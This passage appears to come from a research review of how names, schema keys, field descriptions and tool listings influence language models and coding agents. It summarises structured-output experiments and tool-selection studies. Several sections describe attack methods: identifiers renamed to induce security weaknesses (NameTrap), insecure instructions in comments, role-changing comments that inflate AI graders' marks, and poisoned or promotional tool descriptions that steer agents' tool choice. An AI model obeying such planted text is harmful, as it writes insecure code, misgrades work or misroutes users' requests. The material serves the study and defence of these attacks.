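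Renaming played a small part in that result. Each altered version used 3 of 14 kinds of rewrite, so only about a fifth of the versions had any renaming, which replaced local variables with synonyms. Nearly half the tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later ended that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Like SchrodingerRepo, the study found a rise in effort. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of successful runs went up by 4% to 23% in all eight combinations, even where the success rate hardly changed.

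Some of Mahmud and colleagues' rewrites added useless code that contained a method name or phrase from the issue. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for such a phrase and was misled by the false matches, which shows how the keyword shortcut can fail. In another, an agent noticed in the project's history that the latest commit had made the code strange, and it undid those changes before making its final edits. An agent can't undo SchrodingerRepo's renaming this way, because the original names stay on disk and there is no commit to revert.

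## Names that work as instructions

In the experiments so far, the names were part of the material a model read. When a program asks a model for structured output, the names are part of what the model writes. A program might ask for a JSON object with one field for the working and one for the answer:

```json
{
  "steps": "3 + 5 = 8, and 8 + 4 = 12",
  "answer": "12"
}
```

The receiving program uses the labels only to find the values, but the model writes each value directly after its label, so it may treat the label as an instruction about what to write.

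### Why a field name matters under constrained decoding

Models sometimes leave out a field or put a friendly sentence before the JSON, and either can break the program that reads it. Constrained decoding prevents this. At each step t, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability pₜ(v). The decoding software works out the set Vₜ of tokens that could still lead to valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

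qₜ(v) = pₜ(v) / Zₜ for v in Vₜ, and 0 otherwise, where Zₜ = Σ pₜ(u) over all u in Vₜ

Suppose a field allows only "yes" or "no", and the model gives "maybe" a probability of 0.5, "yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.2. Ruling out "maybe" leaves Zₜ = 0.5, so "yes" rises to 0.6 and "no" to 0.4.

The mask affects keys and values differently. Where the schema requires the key `steps`, the software forces the model to write it, however low a probability the model gave it. Inside a free-text value, nearly every token is valid, so Zₜ is close to 1 and the model writes almost as it would without the mask. Its probabilities still depend on all the preceding text, which now includes the key.

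The mask guarantees the form of the output but not its content. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that process orders. Under a JSON schema, the small model Gemma-2-2B produced a valid object every time, but only 2% had the right content. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81% right.

The mask could cancel the benefit of a well-worded key, but Yifan Le derives a limit on its effect. For a given key, let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's output distributions with and without the mask. On a score from 0 to 1, the mask can change the expected result by at most √(D/2). If one key scores higher than another without the mask, it will still score higher with the mask when the difference exceeds the sum of the two keys' limits. For example, if D were 0.02 for both keys, each limit would be 0.1, so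 a difference of more than 0.2 would be enough. Smaller differences may also persist. Le didn't measure D, so the derivation shows how a key's effect could persist under the mask but doesn't predict how large it will be.

### One instruction in four places

A schema can appear as text in the prompt, which the model reads, and as rules that the decoding software enforces. Le tested four conditions, in which the sentence that replaced the key `steps`, "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps", appeared only in the enforced key, only in the prompt, in both, or in neither.

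Seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters attempted problems from two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and Math500 (harder competition problems). In the main runs, they always chose the most probable valid token. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent and the interaction in percentage points.

| | Neither | Key only | Prompt only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
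| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.06 | 79.38 | 77.63 | 73.09 | −8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27 | 89.08 | 84.15 | 88.10 | −3.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.38 | 69.83 | 77.03 | 76.72 | −6.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.57 | 89.76 | 88.93 | 91.13 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.40 | 15.39 | 13.65 | 23.73 | +4.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.50 | 48.45 | 63.46 | 68.46 | +17.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.53 | 76.35 | 82.18 | 82.79 | +3.79 |

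Changing only the enforced key raised accuracy for five models and lowered it for two, and the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero for all seven. Qwen2.5-7B gained almost 8 points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 12.

The interaction measures whether the two changes simply add up:

interaction = both − prompt only − key only + neither

Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 60.50% with neither change. Changing only the prompt raised it to 63.46%, and changing only the key lowered it to 48.45%. If these effects were additive, making both changes would have lowered accuracy to about 51%. Instead it rose to 68.46%, so the interaction is about 17 points.

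Le describes such a result as synergy between two channels of instruction, but a mismatch between the prompt and the output may explain it more simply. In the key-only condition, the prompt described a field called `steps`, but the software forced the model to write a different name. This may have confused Llama-3.2-3B, and changing both places removed the mismatch. A developer who renames a field would normally change both places too, so the fairest practical comparison is between "neither" and "both". On that comparison, six of the seven models improved, by 3 to 14 points, and Qwen2.5-3B lost 2. Mismatch can't explain everything, though, because Qwen2.5-3B did better with either change alone than with both.

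The evidence from Math500 is weaker. Changing only the key had a clear effect on just two models, and it lowered both scores. The DeepSeek model fell from 41.8% to 24.0% and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from 38.4% to 34.2%. With the sentence in both places, the DeepSeek model scored 47.4%, its best result.

Some effects also depend on how the software picks tokens. Le repeated the experiment three times with random sampling, in which less probable tokens can also be picked. On GSM8K, the key still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 7.9 points and still lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 13.6, but the DeepSeek model's gain of 6.4 points became a loss of 13.4.

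The main limitation is that Le tested only one key that gave an instruction, a twelve-word sentence that no programmer would use as an identifier. The supposedly neutral key, `steps`, already suggests writing out steps, so the comparison is between a weak hint and an explicit request. The experiment also lacked the two checks suggested earlier, an irrelevant key of the same length and a measure of how long the models reasoned. The models were small, and one could hardly do the task.

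### Schema descriptions that contradict the prompt

A schema can also attach a description to each field, which is a more natural place for instructions than the key. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) tested what happens when these descriptions conflict with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Lin used larger and more recent models than Le did.

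The models sorted 48 short workplace messages by how they argue, for example whether the conclusion comes before the reason. The four categories had invented names (`tomil`, `varek`, `selmo` and `drava`), so the models had to rely on the definitions. Lin put correct definitions in the schema or in the system prompt. In the conflict condition, the system prompt had the correct definitions and the schema matched them to the wrong categories. The last column comes from a separate test in which the definitions were only in the schema and the model had to fill in a reasoning field before choosing a category. All figures are average accuracy in percent over five runs.

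| | Schema only | System prompt only | Conflict | Schema with reasoning field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | – |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100 | 100 | 75.8 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 7.1 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 65.8 | 97.5 |
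| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 81.7 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium reasoning | 97.9 | 98.8 | 94.2 | – |

When the system prompt and the schema gave conflicting definitions, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 nearly always followed the system prompt. GPT-5.5 followed it on about three quarters of the messages. It made no mistakes when the definitions agreed, so the schema almost certainly caused its errors on the rest.

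Haiku's 7% is the most revealing result, because random guessing among four equally common categories would get about 25% right. Scoring well below that requires choosing wrong categories systematically, so Haiku must usually have followed the schema. Shen and colleagues found a similar directional effect with donor names, but here the cause is a description.

Testing the prompt and the description separately isn't enough. GPT-5.5 scored 100% with the definitions in either one, and those scores gave no sign that a wrong description could override a correct prompt.

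The test used only 48 messages, so the smaller differences mean little. For example, Opus 4.8's 6.7-point drop without reasoning is about three messages per run. Repeating the runs shows how consistent a model is on these messages, but not how it would do on others. Lin also tried tasks with several fields and found no reliable effect of where the instructions were placed.

### Short keys and the order of fields

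The `reasoning` field in Lin's last column raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in the five configurations with results. The name may not explain the gain, because adding a field also lets the model work out the answer before stating it. The same field under a meaningless name might have helped just as much.

Sonnet 4.6 complicates this explanation, because the field raised its score by 17.5 points even when it could already reason before answering. But turning that reasoning on hadn't improved its score, so perhaps the model made little use of it on such short messages.

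The order of the fields should matter too. If `steps` comes first, the model can use its working when it writes the answer. Otherwise, the steps can only justify an answer already written, although the name `steps` could still influence that answer through the copy of the schema in the prompt.

Neither study tested this prediction. Le kept the order fixed, and Lin always put the reasoning field first. The studies also didn't compare short keys such as `reasoning`, `notes` and `field1` while keeping everything else the same. There is still no good evidence that an ordinary field name works as an instruction.

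### Informing a model and being obeyed

Grammar is a poor guide to whether a name is an instruction. Function names are often imperatives, such as `send_email` or `delete_user`, but they label what the functions do, and an agent that carried out every one it read would be useless.

Conversely, an instruction may only describe the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) discusses the files in which developers leave guidance for coding agents. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command but may only record how the code looked when a developer wrote the line. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the model this file with a note that it must follow the contents exactly, while the model sees ordinary code only when the agent opens a file. The model may therefore give the same words more weight in the guidance file than in the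 code.

A name can change a model's behaviour by informing the model or by acting as an instruction. It informs if it changes what the model treats as true about a function, field or piece of data. Its effect should then shrink once the model has a better source on the same point. For example, Li and colleagues found that a parameter name made models less likely to use a tool, and that identical field descriptions removed the effect. A name acts as an instruction if the model does what the words say even though they give no relevant information about the thing they label.

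Le's instructing key comes closest to meeting this stricter test because its sentence adds no facts about the mathematics problem, but without an irrelevant key for comparison, the question remains open. Output fields pose a further difficulty of their own. The model has to produce the contents that a name like `summary_in_french` describes, so the description is also a request. A test could separate the two by using a key that tells the model to do something unrelated to the key's own value, such as write the next field in capital letters.

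Lin's descriptions don't meet the test, because even a false definition is information. But they show that a model can rely on false information in a schema instead of correct information in the system prompt.

### Commands in code that a model reads

*NameTrap* reports the strongest effect of names on agents' behaviour, but its names contained no commands. The researchers removed lines from Python files in popular projects and had coding agents complete the files. They kept only files in which an agent had never introduced a particular security weakness in ten attempts. They then renamed identifiers to suggest, for example, that data came from a trusted source. Agents introduced the weakness much more often with these names than with neutral or random ones, as the earlier comparison of renaming schemes showed.

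This is a clear case of informing, since the agent's shortcut might have been reasonable if the data had come from a trusted source. When *NameTrap* added a sentence to the prompt asking for code without known kinds of security weakness, the average rate across 30 combinations of agent and model fell only from 22.3% to 19.2%, and it rose in 15 of them. That result fits this reading, because a general reminder to be careful doesn't contradict a false claim that the data is safe. It would have been more informative to tell the agents where the data actually came from and see whether the names lost their effect.

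Some of the measured effect may come from how the researchers selected the names. They kept a set of names only after it had produced the weakness in a trial with the same agent and model, but they didn't require the neutral and random names to pass a trial. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because names built with one model often worked on others. For one kind of weakness, they succeeded at least once in 171 of 261 pairings of different models. Susceptibility ranged from 5% to 75% between models running in the same agent program.

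Explicit instructions in comments seem to have a larger effect. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) gave ten open models code to complete. When comments contained insecure instructions, 77–92% of the completions had a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 2–5% without those instructions. The models and tasks differ from those in *NameTrap*, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

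Even this result may come from prediction rather than obedience. In ordinary code, the lines after a comment usually do what the comment describes, so a model that only predicts the next lines would produce the same result. Four of the ten models were base models, which have no special training in following requests.

Grading experiments come much closer to the stricter test, because a demand for high marks is not evidence that the code works. In *The Compliance Paradox*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2026) hid such demands in student programs and asked nine models to grade them. They counted a success when a model's grade rose more than 15 points out of 100 above its grade for the unaltered program. The most effective method, which used comments to give the grader a new role, succeeded 96% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2, 72% with GPT-5 and 30% with GPT-5 Mini.

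The same study included commands in identifiers, but its results don't show how often a model obeys a command in a name alone. Sahoo and colleagues report that renaming was less effective against larger models, but they give no separate success rate for function or variable names. Their renaming category also covered emojis, text in other languages and ciphers, and the emoji version changed comments and strings as well as names.

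Research on tools has a similar gap. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested a malicious tool whose description told agents to call it before another tool, which worked 93% of the time on average. The tool had the same name in this version and four others, so comparing them shows the effect of the other fields but not of the name.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) assumes that an attacker may control the names of files an agent handles, as well as their contents. This is a sensible precaution, but there seems to be no controlled study of how often agents obey commands in file names or in the column names of a table. A direct test would put the same harmless command in a function name, a file name, a column name and a comment, and compare its effect in each place with that of irrelevant text of the same length.

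## Experiments on how agents choose between tools

An agent with several tools for the same job has to choose one based on their names, descriptions and parameter schemas, before it has seen any of them work. In some experiments on this choice, every tool could do the job, and researchers recorded which listings the model chose. In others, only one tool was right, and researchers changed the names to see whether the model still chose it.

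### The same job under different listings

Li and colleagues started from the metadata of 367,174 MCP tools in five public registries and identified 288 that send email. Of these, 169 were named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters. The most common set (`to`, `subject`, `body`, `cc` and `bcc`) accounted for only 15% of those 169 tools.

Real tools tend to differ in several fields, so the registries can't show which difference affects a model's choice. Li and colleagues therefore wrote their own listings for five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, and creating an issue or a pull request on GitHub. In each comparison, a model received a request and two, three or five candidate tools that differed in only one field, apart from a random two-letter suffix used to distinguish them. For names and parameters, some candidates used a form common in the registries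 and the others used a rarer one. For descriptions, some explained the parameters and the others were one short sentence.

Each task had 50 requests, none of which mentioned a server or tool name, and each candidate appeared equally often in every position in the list. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. The researchers turned off thinking before the call for every model except Gemini, where they set it to the minimum. No tool ran, because the experiment recorded only which one the model called.

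The table shows the two forms for the email task. The last column gives the number of estimates whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, across all tasks and models with three candidates.

| Field | Common or fuller form | Other form | Clear effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server name | `email-server` | `message-server` | 19 of 29 |
| Tool name | `send_email` | `send_gmail` | 6 of 29 |
| Description | explains parameters and result | one short sentence | 21 of 30 |
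| Parameter schema | `to`, `subject`, `body` | `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` | 23 of 28 |

### From a coefficient to a choice

The estimates come from a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choices among alternatives. It gives the tool at place i in the list the probability

Pr(i) = exp(β·xᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ + γⱼ)

where xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the common or fuller form and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β measures how strongly that form attracts the model, and γᵢ measures the advantage of place i over the last place. Estimating both together separates a preference for a listing from a preference for its place in the list.

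Suppose one of three email tools has the favoured form and its position makes no difference. A model choosing at random would pick it 33% of the time. For GPT-5.4 mini, the coefficient for the tool name was 1.98. Each of the other two tools contributes exp(0) = 1, and exp(1.98) is about 7.24, so the model would choose the favoured tool with probability 7.24 / (7.24 + 1 + 1), or about 78%. The coefficient for the parameter schema was 4.13. Since exp(4.13) is about 62.2, the probability is 62.2 / 64.2, or about 97%.

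The 78% comes from the largest of the six clear tool-name effects, so it is not typical of tool names. GPT-5.4 mini's preference may also have been sensible, because `send_gmail` sounds like it works only with Gmail accounts.

### Which fields mattered

Tool names rarely made a clear difference. Server names did so more often, though in two cases the model favoured the rarer name. Parameter schemas had the largest effects, with a median size of 3.82 against 1.48 for server names, and 22 of their 23 clear effects favoured the common form. Most of the five unclear estimates also favour the common form. Four are above 11, because the model chose the common form so consistently that the size of the effect can't be estimated precisely. In two further cases, the model chose the common form every time, so there is no finite estimate.

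This ranking depends heavily on the forms that Li and colleagues compared. The two tool names for a task always meant nearly the same thing, such as `place_order` and `create_order`, but the two parameter schemas often differed in how informative they were. In the weather task, one schema used `location` and the other used `input`. In the issue task, one tool had four named fields and the other accepted a single dictionary, `params_dict`, without listing its contents. Models chose the named fields in 93–100% of trials. A careful programmer would do the same, because using the dictionary meant guessing what to put in it. Tool names might also have had a large effect if they had been as unequal as `create_issue` and `tool_7`.

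The order task is a fairer test of the effect of form alone. Both tools listed the same three fields, but one wrapped them in an outer object. Four of the five models tended to choose the tool without the wrapper, and DeepSeek showed no clear preference.

The models also tended to choose tools whose descriptions explained the parameters, and all 21 clear effects were in that direction. But the effect seems to depend on how the other tools are described. In the email task, Gemini's coefficient was 3.50 when one of the three tools had a fuller description and −1.83 when two of them did, so Gemini may have favoured the tool whose description differed from the other two.

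Li and colleagues also ran a version of the email task in which two tools differed in all four fields at once. The parameter schema still had the largest coefficient for four of the five models, and the coefficient for tool names never exceeded 1.66.

### What a parameter name tells a model

To find out why parameter names matter, the researchers offered five models two email tools that differed in only one parameter. The table shows how often the models chose the tool with the new parameter name. A model with no preference would choose it half the time.

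| Change to one tool | Chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| `to` becomes `recipient_id` | 1–10 |
| `to` becomes `receiver` | 35–51 |
| `body` becomes `text` | 46–55 |
| `to` becomes `recipient_id`, and matching fields have the same description | 40–50 |

`receiver` did much better than `recipient_id` even though it didn't appear in any of the requests, so the models weren't just looking for words that the request and the listing had in common. The difference must come largely from what the names mean. The requests contained email addresses, which suit a field called `receiver` but not one that seems to require some other identifier.

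The last row supports this reading. When the matching fields had identical descriptions, the models no longer had to infer the fields' contents from their names, and most of the penalty disappeared. This is good evidence that models treat parameter names as information about a tool, although it comes from the models' choices, not from measurements of their internals, and rests mainly on one poorly chosen name.

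The wording of the request also affects which tool a model chooses. In the pull-request task, one tool had separate `owner` and `repo` fields and the other had a single `repository` field. When the request named the owner and the repository separately, all five models favoured the tool with separate fields. When it gave them as one path, such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`, the preference weakened in every model, and Qwen's reversed, with its coefficient falling from 6.05 to −1.01. The choice seems to depend on how easily the information in the request fits each tool's fields.

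Agents' judgements about which tool suits a request are usually helpful. Li and colleagues gave one email tool an optional `cc` field, for sending a copy to someone else. When the request included sending a copy, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second in the list. Otherwise, they chose it about half the time.

But when the tool with the `cc` field also used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in only 53–67% of the trials that asked for a copy. In the rest, they chose the other tool, which couldn't send one. Most of the study measures preferences between equally good tools, but here a parameter name led models to choose a tool that couldn't do what the user had asked.

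### The pull of first place

When the listings differed only in a name, the models often chose the first tool. With two candidates in the order task, all five did so in 92–100% of trials in which the server or tool names differed. With three candidates in the issue task, four of the five chose the first tool in 79–96% of trials when only the tool names differed. Only a stronger difference, such as unwrapped fields, overcame this tendency. In the order task, GPT-5.4 mini chose the tool with unwrapped fields in 97% of trials and the first-listed tool in only 51%.

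This partly explains why the name effects are so small. If a model always takes the first tool, the experiment can't detect whether the model prefers one name to another. Taking the first tool is also a reasonable way to break a tie, since every candidate could do the job. The models had little or no opportunity to compare the listings in writing before calling a tool.

Writing a short chain of thought before choosing doesn't seem to remove the habit, though. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, had seven models do this. They used ten groups, each with five real online services that do the same thing, such as converting an address into coordinates, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They sent each request to the model five times, so that every service was listed first once.

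They measured bias as the distance between a model's choices and an even split among the K options:

δ = ½ · Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to option i. The result is the fraction of choices that would have to change to make the split even. For places in the list, it ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A model would score 0.50 if it chose the first of five tools 70% of the time and split the rest equally. For the services themselves, the bias was between 0.25 and 0.37. Models relied more on position when they had no clear favourite among the services.

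The effect can be even larger with identical tools. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) took requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling, and gave models two copies of the tool each request needed. GPT-4.1 made a correct call to the first copy in 80% of cases and to the second in 14%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first copy in 77% of cases and never used the second.

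Some of that gap may be due to the tools' names. In the set-up that Faghih and colleagues describe, the first tool's name ended in 1 and the second's in 2. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison but averaged over both orders, so position could not explain the result. Qwen2.5-7B still chose the tool with the 1 in its name 73% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B chose it 66% of the time. A single digit can evidently affect which tool a model chooses when nothing else distinguishes them, perhaps because the digit looks like a ranking.

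### Claims that make a tool more attractive

In their main experiment, Faghih and colleagues again offered two copies of a tool, edited the description of one, and tested the copies in both orders. When the edited description claimed without support that the tool was the best for the job and advised using it, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used that copy more than seven times as often as the original. Combining several such edits raised the ratio to about 12 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 11 to 1 for Qwen. The edits mostly redirected calls from one copy to the other. GPT-4.1 used at least one copy correctly for 81% of requests with identical descriptions and 79% with the most effective single claim.

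Of the ten models Faghih and colleagues tested, o4-mini was the most sensitive to this kind of claim, even though it is a reasoning model. It used the tool with the claim in 87% of cases and never used the original.

Sneh and colleagues let a language model revise both the name and the description of a tool over several rounds, guided by how often the tool was chosen. They used the same groups of five services as Blankenstein and colleagues, so each tool would get about 20% of the choices in an even split. For comparison, they added a fixed set of promotional claims to the original description and left the name unchanged. The table gives the average share of choices that went to the altered tool.

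| | Original listing | Revised name and description | Claims added to description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19% | 74% | 76% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 46% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 38% |

The results for the revised listings are the best of up to ten attempts per tool, so luck inflates them somewhat, but not enough to explain a rise from 20% to 82%. They don't show how much the names contributed, because the researchers changed names and descriptions together. Claims in the description alone worked better on five of the six models.

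Tool listings that Sneh and colleagues tuned on one model often worked on others too. DeepSeek chose tools with these listings about 60% of the time, whichever model had written the listings, while Gemini and Llama mostly chose them 20–40% of the time. Rewriting the descriptions in neutral language reduced the effect but did not remove it.

### Why plain name changes do less

A few words in a tool's description can multiply its use by seven, while a new name usually has no effect. The most likely reason is that only the descriptions added new claims. `create_order` means almost the same thing as `place_order`, so a model has no reason to prefer one over the other.

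The edits that had little effect in Faghih and colleagues' study support this explanation. With descriptions rewritten in a professional tone, GPT-4.1 chose the edited tool 1.1 times as often as the original, and Qwen chose the two about equally often. Adding a translation also had almost no effect. These edits changed the wording without making the tool sound better, much like swapping one good name for another.

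Names can have large effects when their meanings differ. The parameter name `recipient_id` implied that a tool needed a different kind of input, and its effect was at least as large as that of the promotional claims. Faghih and colleagues' ratios of 7.5 to 1 and 12 to 1 correspond to logit coefficients of about 2.0 and 2.5, while the schema coefficient for GPT-5.4 mini was 4.13. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, and because averaging over both orders makes the ratios smaller than they would be without position effects.

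The researchers also chose their changes differently. Li and colleagues took names that real developers use, while Sneh and colleagues searched for the listing a model was most likely to choose. Such a search shows how far someone with a motive could push a model's choices, but it is a poor guide to how much ordinary differences in naming matter.

A tool's name also matters less when it comes with a good description. Blankenstein and colleagues replaced all the tool names in a group with random strings and, separately, scrambled the descriptions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling the descriptions of the tools and their parameters shifted about 45% of the choices. Changing only the names had smaller and less predictable effects. Scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the least effect, but this doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because the parameter names stayed the same.

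The wording of the listings only partly explains which services models choose. Blankenstein and colleagues tried to predict each service's share of the choices from seven features, including the length of its description and how closely it resembled the requests. The features accounted for less than 40% of the variation in every model. When the researchers scrambled the descriptions, the choices became more concentrated, so the models must have been following some other cue.

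Familiarity may be one cue that models use to choose between tools. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on 3.5 million tokens of text about a single language-detection service, that service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% that an even split would give.

### One correct tool under a different name

When every available tool can do the task, a model's preference for one may be unfair to the developers of the others, but it doesn't necessarily harm the user. Tests with only one correct tool show whether names can lead a model to choose the wrong one.

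*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, now mainly of historical interest because its models are so old. It used 105 requests and a collection of 568 tools. It misspelled some tool names, replaced others with random strings or spelled them backwards, and shuffled names among the tools, but left the descriptions correct. The table shows how often models and people chose the right tool.

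| Correct choices (%) | Original | Misspelled | Random or reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75 | 59 | 70 | 56 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 77 | 84 | 60 |
| People | 89 | 89 | 89 | 86 |

GPT-4 did no worse when names were meaningless, so the descriptions must have been enough. (Its slightly higher score is probably due to chance.) Misleading names made it do much worse but hardly affected people. Similarly, in the experiments on code, several models coped well with anonymous names but not with names borrowed from another program.

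The table understates how much shuffled names hurt accuracy. In half the tests behind each altered column, Ye and colleagues changed the parameters instead of the tool names, which they found had little effect on which tool a model chose. If GPT-4 still chose correctly about 80% of the time on those tests, it must have done so only about 40% of the time when the tool names were shuffled.

GPT-3.5 had more trouble with misspelled tool names than with random ones. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models' tendency to correct errors. If a model corrects a misspelled tool name when it writes the call, the call will name a tool that doesn't exist.

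Later tests cover a wider range of changes. According to *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026), Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) studied function calling under several disturbances, including changes to the toolkit. The 2026 paper focuses on interfaces that change after deployment while the tools behind them keep working as before. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) includes a test that rewrites descriptions so they no longer share phrases with the request, which should reveal which models only match words.

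Renaming some tools can reduce a model's accuracy more than renaming others. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) renamed three tools that a model was learning to use, including one that looks up map coordinates and one that calculates distances. In one set of results, after 400 steps of training, renaming two of the tools reduced accuracy to 88–90% of its previous level, while renaming the distance tool made practically no difference.

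*One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, October 2026) replaced every tool and parameter name in 2,501 BFCL tasks with a neutral label such as `function_01` or `arg_01`, but kept the descriptions. Accuracy fell only about two points, from 63.7% to 61.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 84.2% to 82.0% for the newer Qwen3.5-4B, so even small models can largely do without informative names when the descriptions are good.

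Familiar tool names misled the older model, Qwen2.5-3B, more than they misled Qwen3.5-4B. In another test, Tajdini and colleagues added a cheaper or faster tool under a new name and requested the cheaper or faster option, so the tool with the familiar name was now the wrong choice. Qwen2.5-3B succeeded in only 24% of these tasks with the original names but in 42% with neutral labels. Only the names differed, so they must have been drawing the model to the familiar tool. Qwen3.5-4B scored 83% with the original names and 81% with neutral labels, so it evidently used the tools' descriptions.

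Parameters can mislead a model in the same way. Tajdini and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which agents called a tool because its parameters suited the request, even though the tool did something else. Choosing by parameters helped models find the email tool with a `cc` field, but it works only when the tool also does the right job.

The largest loss was in AgentLM-7B, an older agent trained on records of agents at work. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it acts through two commands, `search` and `click`. When Tajdini and colleagues renamed these to `find` and `press`, its average reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5. The agent still scored 75.7 when a layer of software replaced the names with neutral labels, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the drop. It may have gone back to using the old commands when it saw names with the same meaning, as models did with the renamed library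 in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment. When each command had a name that suggested the other action, the agent earned no reward.

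## Tests on unfamiliar interfaces and invented names

Many interfaces are unfamiliar to a model because a company wrote them for its own use or because they changed after the model was trained. Researchers study this by renaming well-known libraries, testing models on new ones, and disguising the actions in a planning puzzle. They also count how often models recommend software packages that don't exist, which shows what happens when a model has to guess a name.

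### Popular libraries under new names

Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, turned pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data, into a library that no model could have seen. They renamed it `monkey` and changed its vocabulary by hand, so that a dataframe became a knowledgeframe and the function `isin`, which checks whether values appear in a list, became `iscontain`. They did the same to NumPy, a library for numerical computing, and called it BeatNum. Each library came with 101 programming problems.

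Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, solved 18.88% of the pandas problems on a single attempt but only 1.47% after the renaming. The prompt didn't indicate that `isin` was now called `iscontain`, so a more informative test supplied documentation for every function a solution needed, giving its name, inputs and a one-sentence description. With this documentation, Codex still solved only 3.58%.

Zan and colleagues also gave this documentation to a much smaller model, CodeGen 350M, for both the original and the renamed libraries. The table shows its Pass@1 in percent.

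| | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| pandas, no documentation | 14.24 | 0.95 |
| pandas, with documentation | 11.21 | 2.14 |
| NumPy, no documentation | 19.31 | 5.15 |
| NumPy, with documentation | 21.41 | 9.47 |

The model did much worse with the new names, even though the functions hadn't changed and were documented in both cases. The documentation had only one sentence per function, which left out a lot, such as how the function handles missing values. The model could fill these gaps from memory only when it saw the old names.

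Documentation helped more in Zan and colleagues' follow-up, *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023). Codex solved 3.40% of the `monkey` problems without documentation, 15.93% with it, and 19.16% when the documentation also included examples of use. The model may have been a newer version, since it also did better without documentation than in the earlier study.

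The gain was larger still on TorchData, a real library released after the main models' training data was collected. Documentation raised Codex's score from 8.08% to 44.10%. However, the TorchData problems may have been easier, because they were based on examples in the library's own documentation and about 60% of them needed only one function. The larger gain therefore does not establish that old names make a renamed library harder to learn than a new one.

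More documentation didn't always raise scores. On the TorchData problems, CodeGen 350M scored 4.40% with no documentation, 7.22% with the basic entries and 13.12% with only the usage examples. A detailed parameter list lowered its score to 3.95%.

### New and changed libraries

In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the documentation test with two libraries that appeared in 2024 and changed a good deal in 2025. The ndonnx library works with arrays of numbers, and numba-cuda runs Python code on graphics processors. The researchers chose models whose training data was unlikely to include the tested versions, and gave the models full specifications of every function a solution required.

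On the 187 numba-cuda problems, the specifications raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 29.95% to 39.04% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 35.88% to 44.22%. On the 169 ndonnx problems, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 27.22% to 37.87%. Both models scored well above zero without documentation because some problems can be solved in ordinary Python.

One failure shows how a familiar name can mislead a model about an unfamiliar library. The ndonnx function `where` takes a condition and two alternatives, and the prompt included this signature. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B nevertheless wrote

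```python
ndonnx.where(y == 0)
```

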